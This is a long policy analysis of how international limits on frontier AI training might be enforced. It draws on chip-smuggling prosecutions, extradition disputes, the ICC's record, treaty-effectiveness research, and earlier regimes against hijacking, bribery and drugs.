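Even successful investigations are slow. Prosecutors say the Thai scheme began in May 2023, and they filed charges almost three years later. Lui's alleged shipments ended in 2024, and the arrest came in October 2026. Between those shipments and the arrest, a thousand smuggled H100s could have completed about two dozen training runs of 10^24 FLOP each.

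### Do the controls leak too much to matter?

The smuggling cases suggest that export controls on AI chips are hard to enforce. Using simple methods such as setting up front companies, lying on forms and changing the boxes, people allegedly moved billions of dollars' worth of servers weighing a hundred kilograms or more each. A Chinese company that wants to avoid the risk of smuggling can often rent the same chips abroad without breaking American law. Smuggling also seems to have continued despite three rounds of tighter rules.

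The counterargument is that export controls can still hurt Chinese buyers even when chips are smuggled past them. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese dealers were selling servers with Nvidia's newest chips for about 50% more than they cost in America. Buyers also get no warranty or official support, and they cannot count on the next delivery. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's most capable AI laboratories, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective.

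The right reading depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to leave Chinese companies with less compute than American ones, smuggling that meets a tenth of demand has not defeated it. The price premium and the complaints suggest that the controls have had some success by this standard, though nobody has measured how much of China's shortage comes from the controls and how much from rising global demand.

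A limit on dangerous training runs has to meet a stricter standard, and the export controls have a poor record against it. A premium of 50% raises the price of a thousand H100s from about $30 million to $45 million, which would deter a university but not a large company or a government. If the allegations are true, each of the three biggest cases in America and Singapore involved enough chips to pass the MIRI ceiling in less than a week. The controls can reduce the supply of chips, but they have not been shown to keep a few thousand away from a determined buyer.

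### If China wanted the limit too

American export controls have to work without help from the destination country. Buying a smuggled Nvidia chip breaks American law but not, as far as anyone has shown, Chinese law. So Chinese police have no reason to search data centres for the chips, Chinese banks have no reason to question the payments, and a request for evidence would fail for lack of dual criminality even if Beijing were willing to answer it. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the servers to the Chinese government itself.

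Most of this would change if China had agreed to the limit. Its police could demand purchase records from a data centre, and its customs officers could stop undeclared servers at the port. Customs officers seem able to do this when told to. In late 2025, after Beijing decided that Chinese companies should buy fewer Nvidia chips, the Financial Times reported that customs teams were checking for the chips in shipments at major ports. Chinese regulators could also investigate payments such as the more than $50 million allegedly transferred from China to Hsu and Hao Global.

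A treaty on AI would also make it easier for countries in between to help. Singapore refuses to enforce export controls imposed by a single country, but it does apply sanctions adopted by the UN Security Council. If it joined a treaty, its police could investigate a forbidden shipment or training run directly, without first having to find a false statement to a server maker.

A treaty would probably define the offence differently from export controls, under which moving a single chip across the border without a licence is a violation. Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, a Chinese university could legally own chips as long as it declared them and kept any larger cluster in a monitored facility. Inspectors could then concentrate on finding undeclared clusters, and most owners would have little reason to hide their chips.

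Chinese support would not end smuggling. Almost every government bans heroin, and traffickers still find buyers. Local officials might protect a profitable data centre, and a ministry in any country could decide that the rules did not apply to its own project. But a smuggler would have to avoid the police at both ends of the route, which none of the defendants in the American cases seems to have had to do. The easiest destination would be a country that had not joined.

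## What happens when a powerful state refuses to cooperate?

A government that rejected an AI limit could shelter a company that had broken it, order the forbidden work, or punish other countries for making arrests. Governments have done all three in hacking and fraud cases.

### Sheltering: Russian hackers who took holidays

Because Russia does not extradite its citizens, American prosecutors usually have to wait until a Russian suspect travels abroad. Vladislav Klyushin, who owned a Moscow technology company with government clients, flew to Switzerland for a skiing holiday in March 2021, and Swiss police arrested him. Prosecutors in Boston accused him and four other Russians of hacking two firms that file American companies' financial reports, then trading shares before the results were public. The group made about $93 million. Switzerland extradited Klyushin within nine months, and an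 American judge later sentenced him to nine years in prison.

The other four stayed in Russia. Klyushin returned there on August 1, 2024, in the largest prisoner exchange between Russia and the West since the Cold War. So did Roman Seleznev, a Russian politician's son who was serving 27 years for stealing and selling card data. Both had served a little over a third of their sentences. In return, Russia released a group that included Evan Gershkovich, an American reporter. A Russian court had convicted him of spying but published no evidence.

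A similar swap followed in February 2025, when the United States returned Alexander Vinnik to Russia in exchange for Marc Fogel, an American teacher whom Russia had jailed for carrying medical cannabis. Vinnik had helped run BTC-e, a cryptocurrency exchange popular with criminals. Greek police arrested him in 2017 while he was on holiday, and the United States, France and Russia all sought his extradition, Russia on a much smaller fraud charge. He reached California only in 2022 and pleaded guilty to a money laundering conspiracy in 2024. In January 2026 France traded a Russian basketball player whom American prosecutors wanted over ransomware for a French researcher held in Russia.

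These men still lost years of their lives after being arrested abroad, and their arrests probably persuade other suspects to stay at home. But prisoner exchanges shorten the punishment and give governments a reason to imprison foreigners. A government would especially want an AI researcher back, because the researcher could resume the forbidden work. A developer who never left home would risk little from a foreign warrant, so other countries would have to rely on keeping chips away from the developer's employer.

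### State direction: Xu Zewei's arrest in Milan

The Chinese government's alleged part in a hacking campaign did not stop Italy from extraditing one of the accused. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* alleges that officers of China's Ministry of State Security directed Xu Zewei, who worked for a private contractor in Shanghai. Prosecutors say that in February 2020 Xu told an officer he had broken into a Texas university's network, and that three days later the officer told him which Covid-19 researchers' mailboxes to target. They also accuse Xu of taking part in Hafnium, a campaign that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software and, according to the FBI, compromised more than 12,700 American organisations.

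Italian police arrested Xu in July 2025, when he came to Milan on holiday. Xu said they had the wrong man. A Milan court approved the extradition in January 2026, and Italy's highest court rejected his appeal on April 16 (ANSA, *Italy extradites Chinese ‘hacker’ to the United States*). The government then made the final decision to extradite him (Bloomberg Law, *Italy Decides to Extradite Chinese Man US Wants for Hacking*, 2026). Italy handed Xu over on April 25, and two days later his lawyers complained that nobody had notified them (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Software piracy, Italia will extradite a Chinese citizen wanted by the US*, 2026). Xu has pleaded not guilty and faces trial in Houston (Fadda, *Taglia da 10 milioni su Zhang Yu*, 2026).

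The whole procedure took less than ten months, while Kim Dotcom's has taken more than fourteen years so far. Hiru News reported that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of fabricating the charges and urged Italy not to become an accomplice. Officials can sometimes claim immunity abroad for acts they carried out for their state, but a government that denies the hacking cannot easily claim it was official business. A government running a secret AI project would face the same problem if one of its engineers were jailed abroad.

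Such arrests are uncommon. The American think tank FDD called Xu's extradition a rare instance of a Chinese hacker reaching an American court (2026, *U.S. Conducts Rare Extradition of Alleged Chinese Cyber Spy*). Montenegro surrendered an alleged Iranian state hacker a few months later (Arghire, 2026, *In Rare Move, Alleged Iranian State Hacker Extradited to US*). Xu's co-defendant, Zhang Yu, is still free, and in October 2026 the State Department offered $10 million for information on his whereabouts (Greig, 2026, *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker*). Even those who are convicted may not serve their full sentences. In November 2024, President Biden granted clemency to Xu Yanjun, an officer of the same Chinese ministry who was serving 20 years for trying to steal aviation secrets, in an exchange for Americans held in China.

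An AI case would also be legally harder. Xu's alleged victims were in Texas, and hacking is a crime in Italy, but a forbidden training run in Shanghai would take place entirely in China. Many extradition treaties allow a state to refuse when the offence happened outside the requesting state, unless the requested state's own law would punish similar conduct abroad. Italy would therefore need a law against training such a model anywhere in the world, which is much broader than the British bill.

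The Chinese state would also be responsible if it had ordered the run and had accepted a duty not to do so. A state that never joined an AI treaty would break no promise by training a large model. Even a member state would not normally be responsible for everything a laboratory did just because it funded the laboratory. Other members would have to show that officials had directed or controlled the forbidden work, and the best evidence would probably be in that state's own files.

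### Retaliation: Meng Wanzhou's arrest in Vancouver

Canada learned in 2018 that a country can suffer for carrying out another country's request. On December 1, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and the daughter of its founder, at the request of the United States, which wanted her for fraud.

The case centered on what Meng told an HSBC executive at a meeting in Hong Kong in August 2013. News reports had linked Huawei to Skycom, a company doing business in Iran, and the bank wanted an explanation. Meng said that Skycom was only a business partner and that Huawei had sold its shares in the company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Huawei CFO Wanzhou Meng Admits to Misleading Global Financial Institution*, she later admitted that Huawei still controlled Skycom and had transferred the shares to another company it controlled.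 Skycom made about $100 million in dollar transactions through HSBC, some of which supported work in Iran that violated U.S. sanctions.

Meng's lawyers argued that the case was really about those sanctions, Courthouse News reported. Canada had dropped most of its own sanctions on Iran by then, so on that reading the case would have lacked dual criminality. Justice Heather Holmes disagreed on May 27, 2020, in the British Columbia Supreme Court's *United States v. Meng*. Fraud in Canada requires dishonesty and a resulting loss, but a risk of loss can be enough, according to the legal site Lawfare. Holmes treated the American sanctions as part of the facts because they explained why a lie could expose the bank to penalties.

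Her reasoning could help enforce an AI limit in a country that has no such limit, much as Singapore has used its fraud law in the Nvidia server cases. If a developer lied about a banned training run and the lie exposed an American cloud company to a US fine, a Canadian court could treat the lie as fraud.

Nine days after Meng's arrest, China detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor, and later charged them with spying. A Chinese court retried a third Canadian, Robert Schellenberg, for drug smuggling and raised his sentence from 15 years to death. China also blocked canola seed from two of Canada's largest exporters. China's official position was that none of this was related to Meng. President Trump made Canada's position harder by saying that he might intervene in her case if it helped him get a trade deal.

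On September 24, 2021, American prosecutors agreed to postpone the charges and withdraw the extradition request. Meng accepted a statement of facts but did not plead guilty. The South China Morning Post's *No crime and no punishment as Meng Wanzhou admits wrongdoing without guilt* notes that she did not have to cooperate further and that the charges would lapse in December 2022. She flew home at once, and within hours China released Kovrig and Spavor, who had spent more than a thousand days in custody.

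The case against Huawei took five more years. In November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted the company on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud (Ganglani, 2026, *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*). The jury cleared it of racketeering, the most serious charge, and Huawei says it will appeal, according to Inquisitr's *Jury clears Huawei of racketeering but convicts it of bank fraud* (2026).

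China did not frighten Canada into releasing Meng early, and Italy surrendered Xu despite knowing what had happened to Canada. But Canada suffered heavily over another country's case, and a smaller or more dependent country might have found a legal reason to let Meng board her flight. In 2021 Canada launched a declaration against detaining foreigners to put pressure on their governments. Dozens of countries have endorsed it, but it includes no penalties. An AI agreement would probably need something firmer, because suspects often change planes in countries other than the one seeking their arrest.

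### Chinese laws against helping foreign investigators

China also threatens penalties against companies and people on its own territory. A 2018 law on judicial assistance bars anyone in China from giving evidence or other help in a foreign criminal case without government approval. The Data Security Law of 2021 similarly bars giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its licence. Another 2021 law lets Chinese companies sue businesses that harm them by carrying out foreign sanctions that Beijing considers discriminatory.

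Under Chinese law, a Chinese cloud company that received a British order for training logs would need its government's permission to comply. If it also did business in the West, it might have to break one country's law to obey another's. Three Chinese banks faced that choice in 2019, when American investigators demanded records about a company suspected of helping to finance North Korea's weapons programme. The banks said Chinese law required a formal mutual legal assistance request. American judges accepted evidence that China rarely produced bank records in response to such requests, held the banks in contempt and fined them $50,000 a day. Such fines work only on companies with assets or business in the United States.

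The United States also has laws of this kind, which restrict what its cloud companies may give foreign police. Because the Chinese rules require approval, Beijing could remove the obstacle whenever it wanted. If China joined an AI agreement, it could approve requests about forbidden training runs in advance.

### Would an international court do better?

In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, a post on a blog for international lawyers, Oscar Pearce recommends studying the International Criminal Court (ICC) because an AI moratorium would mostly have to restrain companies and researchers, and the ICC is the leading example of an international body that enforces obligations on individuals. He is especially worried about a company that does forbidden work in a lax country and profits from it elsewhere, since no national regulator could keep track of everything the company did.

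The ICC tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Pearce thinks an AI agreement could borrow its principle of complementarity, under which the court takes a case only if no state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. If Britain put the director from Manchester on trial, an AI court with this rule would not take the case. It could do so if the country of refuge staged a sham investigation to protect the director.

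He also recommends the ICC's rules on cooperation. Members must arrest and hand over suspects and supply evidence when the court asks. They cannot refuse on the grounds that the suspect is their citizen or that their own law defines the crime differently, since one statute defines the crimes for all members. A single statute for AI offences would remove the mismatch between the British and American bills.

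The difficulty is getting states to keep their promises. By late 2025 the court had issued about 60 public arrest warrants, and roughly half of the suspects were still at large.

| Suspect | Warrant | Where the suspect was | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Putin, president of Russia | March 2023 | Mongolia, September 2024; Tajikistan, October 2025 | No arrest |
| Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister of Israel | November 2024 | Hungary, April 2025 | No arrest; Hungary announced that it would leave the court |
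| Osama Njeem, Libyan police commander | January 2025 | Italy, January 2025 | Arrested, released and flown home on an Italian government aircraft |
| Rodrigo Duterte, former president of the Philippines | March 2025 | The Philippines, March 2025 | Arrested and put on a plane to The Hague the same day |

The only government in this table that handed over its suspect, the Philippines, had left the court in 2019. Its officials said they were acting on a request from Interpol. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had by then fallen out badly with the Duterte family, so domestic politics probably mattered more than any legal duty. Mongolia, which gets nearly all its fuel from Russia, ignored a clear legal duty. The court's judges referred it to the assembly of member states, which can't impose real penalties. Italy freed the court's suspect in January 2025 but surrendered Xu to the United States 15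 months later, which suggests that states care a great deal about who is asking.

An ICC warrant still has some effect. Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa in 2023 because the host would have had a duty to arrest him. But the United States, China, Russia and India have never joined the court. The United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges in 2025, and Russia has put some of these officials on a wanted list. An AI court could expect similar treatment if it charged the head of a leading laboratory that its home country wanted to protect.

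Pearce concedes much of this, including that the ICC cannot try companies, that the crimes it tries are arguably far worse than exceeding a training limit, and that governments are unlikely to accept an international criminal court for AI. His narrower advice, to reuse the court's rules, seems sound for the shared definition of crimes. Complementarity is less suited to AI because it takes so long to apply. In November 2021 the Philippines asked the court to leave the killings in Duterte's drug war to Philippine investigators. Judges did not finally reject its argument until July 2023, enough time for a developer to finish about 20 training runs of a month each.

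### When rivals have worked together

Hostile governments cooperate when they want the same thing. In 2017 American investigators gave Chinese police a tip about a fentanyl seller, and two years later a court in Hebei province convicted nine people. That year China also put all variants of fentanyl under control, which stopped chemists from evading the law by slightly changing the molecule. An AI limit would need a similarly broad definition.

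The drug work also shows how easily governments use cooperation as a bargaining chip. China suspended its drug cooperation with the United States in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. It resumed after presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Cooperation between Russia and the United States on ransomware also ended soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. In January 2022, six weeks before the invasion, Russian security officers had raided the homes of 14 alleged members of the REvil gang at Washington's request. Russian courts eventually convicted several of them, mainly of offences involving stolen card data.

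Police forces can cooperate very quickly. Xinhua's *Computer systems sabotage suspect repatriated from Vietnam* (2026) describes the case of Pan, whom China accused of leading a phishing and malware operation. Vietnam and China have a bitter dispute over islands in the South China Sea, but Vietnamese police arrested Pan on June 4, 2026, and he was back in China two days later. Italy took more than nine months to surrender Xu. Two days give a court hardly any time to consider whether the accusations are true, so most democracies could not act this fast.

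Nuclear security offers better evidence that cooperation can survive bad relations. China had supplied Ghana and Nigeria with small research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs. Chinese and American specialists, working with the International Atomic Energy Agency, converted both reactors to safer fuel and returned the original uranium to China in 2017 and 2018. The Nigerian operation took place during a trade war between China and the United States. Both governments wanted to keep the uranium from terrorists, and neither had to give up anything it valued.

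The United States and China have cooperated most easily against drug dealers and unsecured uranium, which neither regarded as a source of national strength. Governments might also not regard an AI model that nobody can control as a source of strength. They would find it harder to see their own most capable laboratories this way, since each government might believe that its own side could keep a powerful system safe.

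### What Washington and Beijing agreed in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China set up regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, in which the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called them an AI dialogue. President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the two names differ less than they appear to. Both versions say the purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

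Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, just after the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China. They agreed on the need for "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). American officials said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

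None of this limits training or obliges either country to investigate anyone. The incident channel could still help enforcement, because an American official who learned of a suspicious training run in China would have somebody to call. The two countries have also had a mutual legal assistance agreement since 2001 that they could build on.

### What the two could compel together

A coalition led by the United States and China would have far more leverage than either country alone. MIRI argues that such a coalition could enforce a ban on superintelligence even if some states stayed out, because most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with one or both powers. The coalition could cut off new chips, ban imports of AI services, restrict visas and impose sanctions. The chips outsiders already owned would gradually wear out. Coalition members would also forbid their citizens to fund,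 teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest on any later trip to a member state.

| Target | What the coalition could probably obtain | What it could not count on |
|---|---|---|
| A country that imports its chips | Chip registers, inspections and a national AI offence | Thorough enforcement after foreign inspectors leave |
| A trading hub such as Singapore | Checks on shipments, shared records and seizures | Surrender of suspects without a court's approval |
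| Russia or North Korea | Fewer new chips and less foreign help | Inspections, or the surrender of their own citizens |
| The United States or China | Whatever each continues to accept | Access to a secret military project |

MIRI cites North Korea as an example of how the world can deal with a state that pursues dangerous technology, but the example also supports the opposite conclusion. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite severe sanctions, many of which China voted for. MIRI argues that one uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe. By that standard, a policy that impoverished and isolated a single holdout without stopping it would have failed. The better argument for the coalition is that advanced AI chips are much harder to make than a crude bomb, so cutting off supply might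 work where sanctions on North Korea did not.

Courts would also limit what the coalition could do. Safeguard Defenders (2023), a campaign group, reported that in March 2023 Italy's highest court refused to return a Chinese citizen to China, after a prosecutor recommended refusal on human rights grounds. Three years later the same court allowed Xu's extradition to the United States. A European country could therefore accept every rule in an AI treaty and still refuse to send a suspect to Beijing. China would have to ask that country to hold the trial itself, or persuade the United States to bring its own charges and request extradition.

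The coalition's greatest weakness would be its inability to force its most powerful members, the United States and China, to comply. If American officials suspected a secret training run at a Chinese military laboratory, no court or stronger state could force the laboratory to admit inspectors, and China would have the same problem with an American laboratory. Short of military action, each government could only publish what it knew, restrict trade or threaten to resume its own training. The threat to resume training might deter both from cheating if each feared an uncontrolled race more than it wanted to win one. But it would work only if each had a good chance of detecting the other's cheating in time.

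## Which features do effective enforcement regimes share, and does AI have them?

Treaties on extradition, evidence, cybercrime and money laundering are a tiny sample of the more than 250,000 that governments have signed. The broadest attempt to measure whether treaties work is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), a review led by Steven Hoffman, a Canadian law professor.

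### What 224 studies of treaties found

Hoffman's team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, according to his summary in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. A co-author told the magazine Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* that the team could combine the results of only 82 of them. Before seeing the results, the team had announced in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* that it would compare treaties by policy area and by enforcement mechanism.

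The studies measured things as different as child labour and trade flows. To put them on one scale, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. A Z above about 2 means chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what governments wanted from them. They found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. The worst results came from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties to gain diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring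 them.

The team also compared four design choices in treaties outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Enforcement mechanisms did, but the term here means penalties against states, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. An AI treaty that only obliged its members to extradite suspects and share evidence would have no such mechanism.

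Treaties also seemed to have the largest effects when researchers measured from signing, much smaller effects when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from entry into force. Hoffman's explanation is that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave. Alternatively, governments may change their laws before they ratify, leaving little to change afterwards.

These results call for caution. A Z-statistic combines the size of an effect with the precision of the study, so a 2% effect with a standard error of 1% has the same Z-statistic as a 20% effect with a standard error of 10%. Some policy areas had too few rigorous studies to draw conclusions. An average can also hide individual successes. Most experts think the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, worked very well, although environmental treaties as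 a group did not.

A harder problem is that states choose which treaties to join. In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein argued that a treaty may merely attract states that would have behaved well anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to von Stein, accepts that the problem is real but argues that a treaty can both attract such states and constrain them. Similarly, governments may agree to sanctions mainly where they already expect to comply. If so, adding sanctions to an unpopular treaty would not make it effective. The review is a good reason to distrust an AI treaty without penalties, but weaker evidence that penalties would make one work.

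### Hijacking

The 1963 Tokyo Convention settled which state had jurisdiction over crimes on aircraft but did not define those crimes, according to The Commonwealth's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*. Governments defined one, hijacking, in The Hague in December 1970, after two years in which hijackings had become almost routine. The Hague Convention covers a person on board an aircraft in flight who seizes or controls it by force or threats. The offence is so narrow that even an accomplice has to be on board, as The Commonwealth's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* points out.

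The convention's main innovation was the duty to extradite or prosecute. A state that finds a hijacker on its territory must either surrender the hijacker or submit the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". It can therefore refuse to extradite its own citizens without simply letting them go free, though prosecutors may still drop a weak case and a court may acquit. Hartmann (2006), in *International Instruments related to the Prevention and Suppression of International Terrorism*, found that later counter-terrorism treaties essentially copied the convention's structure.

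Hijackings of American aircraft, including failed attempts, fell from 124 in 1968–1972 to 11 in 1973–1976, by the count of the economist William Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*. But the convention was only one of several changes in a short period:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 1970 | Cuba, the hijackers' favourite destination, makes hijacking a crime |
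| December 1970 | States sign the Hague Convention |
| January 1972 | The United States orders tighter screening of passengers |
| January 1973 | American airports start searching every passenger, with metal detectors |
| February 1973 | The United States and Cuba agree to return hijackers or put them on trial; police must attend every checkpoint |

Landes estimated that there would have been at least 41 more American hijackings by late 1976 without universal screening and the higher chance of capture that followed. He attributed about 55% of the reduction to screening that stopped people before they boarded, and the rest to the greater risk of capture afterwards. The agreement with Cuba can explain only part of the remaining 45%. In 1969, 96% of hijackers were trying to reach Cuba, but by 1972 only 25% were. If that share had stayed the same, the agreement could account for at most a quarter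 of the 45%, or about 11% of the hijackings prevented. The agreement was also a bilateral deal separate from the Hague Convention, which Cuba did not join until 2001.

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, used records of 828 hijackings worldwide. After Cuba made hijacking a crime, the rate of new attempts to divert planes there fell by about a third. After the measures of early 1973, the rate of new attempts on flights from American airports fell by about 80%. Three of those measures took effect within about a month, so nobody can fully separate the effect of metal detectors from that of the Cuban agreement. None of the policies had a significant effect on hijackings by terrorists, though there were few to study.

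*UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but led terrorists to take hostages in other ways. It found no discernible effect of international agreements on terrorism.

The evidence for screening is much stronger than the evidence for the Hague Convention. The convention may have closed some havens, but no study has isolated its effect. The strongest evidence for any legal change concerns Cuba's own law, which the Cuban government passed because it no longer wanted the hijackers. For an AI limit, this suggests that a duty to extradite or prosecute would add little in a country that wanted to keep the developer, and that checks before a training run starts would do more.

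### Bribery

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997. The 46 countries that have joined it must punish companies and people who bribe foreign officials to win business. Experts from two other member countries examine each country's laws and cases, visit it and draft a report, which the country cannot block. The convention also bars prosecutors from considering the national economic interest or relations with another state.

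By the end of 2018 only about half of the members had punished anyone for foreign bribery. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International rated just two countries, the United States and Switzerland, as active enforcers. This is largely because a country gains jobs when its exporters win contracts by bribing foreign ministers, while the harm falls elsewhere.

The best-known example is Britain, which in 2006 dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE's dealings with Saudi Arabia after the Saudis threatened to stop sharing intelligence. The other members criticised Britain for years, and it passed a much tougher bribery law in 2010, so peer review had some effect, but slowly. The United States, the convention's most active enforcer, has also pulled back. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcing the American foreign bribery law, and prosecutors resumed that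 June under narrower guidelines.

Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky (2018) tested whether the reviews change what companies do. They surveyed foreign firms in Vietnam using a method that lets managers reveal bribes without directly admitting to them. Bribery by firms from member countries fell after a tougher round of reviews began in 2010. In a later paper with two co-authors, they found signs that firms from countries outside the convention had started to bribe more. Similarly, an AI limit could lead developers in countries outside the agreement to take over work that members had banned.

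### Drugs

Wide membership and legal duties are not enough to make enforcement effective. The 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking has both, but it has had limited success. More than 190 parties have joined it. They must make trafficking a crime, confiscate the proceeds, help one another gather evidence, and extradite or prosecute suspects. They may not cite bank secrecy as a reason to withhold records.

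The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that the world produced about 3,700 tonnes of cocaine in 2023, almost five times its estimate for 1990. The office's methods have changed since then, but hardly enough to explain the increase. Production might have grown even more without the convention. Still, police face a huge number of farmers, smugglers and dealers, and when they arrest some, others usually take their place.

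Drug enforcement has worked better where it had fewer targets. In 1995 American authorities shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine in the country. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia (2009) found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. But the price returned to normal within four months, and purity nearly recovered within 18 months, because producers found other suppliers.

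A government in firm control of its territory can also do more than any treaty. The Taliban banned opium poppies in Afghanistan in 2022, and the UN estimates that the area under cultivation fell by 95% the next year. Myanmar then became the world's largest producer of opium.

### Six features and a test

These cases, together with the record on evidence requests and international arrest warrants, suggest six features that help enforcement.

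| Feature | A regime that had it | A regime that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments share an interest in stopping the conduct | The 1973 agreement between the United States and Cuba, each of which wanted the other to punish hijackers | The Anti-Bribery Convention, because exporting countries profit from bribes |
| The offence is clearly defined | The Hague Convention | The general UN treaty on terrorism, which states have negotiated since 2000 without agreeing on a definition |
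| Violations are easy to detect | Rules against hijacking, because the crew can report it at once | The Anti-Bribery Convention, because both sides hide the payment |
| A few gatekeepers control something violators need | The Montreal Protocol, because few companies made the chemicals | The 1988 drug convention |
| States that do not comply pay a cost | The Montreal Protocol, whose members may not trade the chemicals with non-members | The International Criminal Court, which cannot seriously punish a member for letting a suspect go |
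| Enforcement is faster than the offence | Airport screening | Mutual legal assistance |

The features do not matter equally. A clear offence is not enough, since trafficking is clearly defined and supply has still grown. Speed was not essential for the Montreal Protocol, which took decades to end about 99% of the use of the chemicals it covers. Damage to the ozone layer builds up gradually, so the members had time to find and close an illegal factory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China using air measurements. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions had fallen again by 2019.

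FATF shows the limits of relying only on penalties against states. Its lists have helped change many laws, but criminals can still choose from thousands of banks and lose very little of their money. Regimes that reduced the forbidden conduct seem to differ from those that mainly produced legislation in two ways: they could detect violations, and they had few gatekeepers to control. Neither feature helps much unless governments share an interest in stopping the conduct, because a government without that interest will not use the tools it has.

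### How limits on AI score

These scores assume that the United States and China have both adopted the limit. If only one had, shared interest would be weak for all three types.

| Feature | Large training runs | Chip transfers | Research bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interest | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Clear offence | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Detectable violations | Partial | Partial | Weak |
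| Few gatekeepers | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Cost for states | Partial | Strong | Weak |
| Speed | Partial | Partial | Weak |

**Large training runs.** Both powers might fear an AI system that nobody can control, but each would also be tempted to train one secretly in case the other did, so their shared interest is only partial. The offence is clear if the law sets a limit in FLOP, but governments would still have to agree on the number. Koopmanschap and Barten list four draft agreements with training ceilings ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

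Whether inspectors could detect a violation also depends largely on the ceiling. A hidden cluster of a thousand H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days but would need about 79 years to reach 10^27. Even a cluster of 100,000, which would be difficult to hide, would need more than nine months. Detection is therefore strong for the highest ceiling and weak for the lowest. Meters built into chips would help, but Ansari finds that the technology most useful for verifying a treaty is also the least mature. H100s already have counters that record their operations, but engineers designed these for finding faults, and an owner might be able to tamper with them.

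The largest cloud companies would be excellent gatekeepers if some of them did not also train large models. Only some states would face penalties, because a coalition could punish a country that imports the coalition's chips but not its own leading members. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations unless each has a technical means of halting the other's training. A member could also leave legally. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

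Similarly, AI enforcement can be fast only in some cases. A cloud company can cut off a customer's access to its chips at once, but evidence from abroad can take from days to many months to arrive, and no cloud company can stop a developer that uses its own chips.

**Chip transfers.** Members would share an interest in keeping undeclared chips out of hidden data centres, though manufacturers and trading hubs would lose sales. The offence is simple to define because it depends on whether a chip is on the controlled list and whether its owner has declared it. Detection would be partial, because inspectors could follow new chips from a handful of factories but would struggle to find those sold before the agreement began.

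Gatekeepers are the greatest strength of chip controls, because so few companies make the chips, their memory and the machines that produce them. States could also face a strong penalty for not cooperating, because a coalition could stop selling chips to any country that passed them on. Enforcement is fast only in part, since customs officers can seize a shipment in a day but the American smuggling cases took years to reach court. Enforcers have some time to spare, because a smuggled chip does no harm until somebody uses it.

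**Research bans.** Governments would be reluctant to ban work that overlaps with ordinary computer science and could help their own industries. Nobody has settled what a ban should cover, either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance but leaves that question open.

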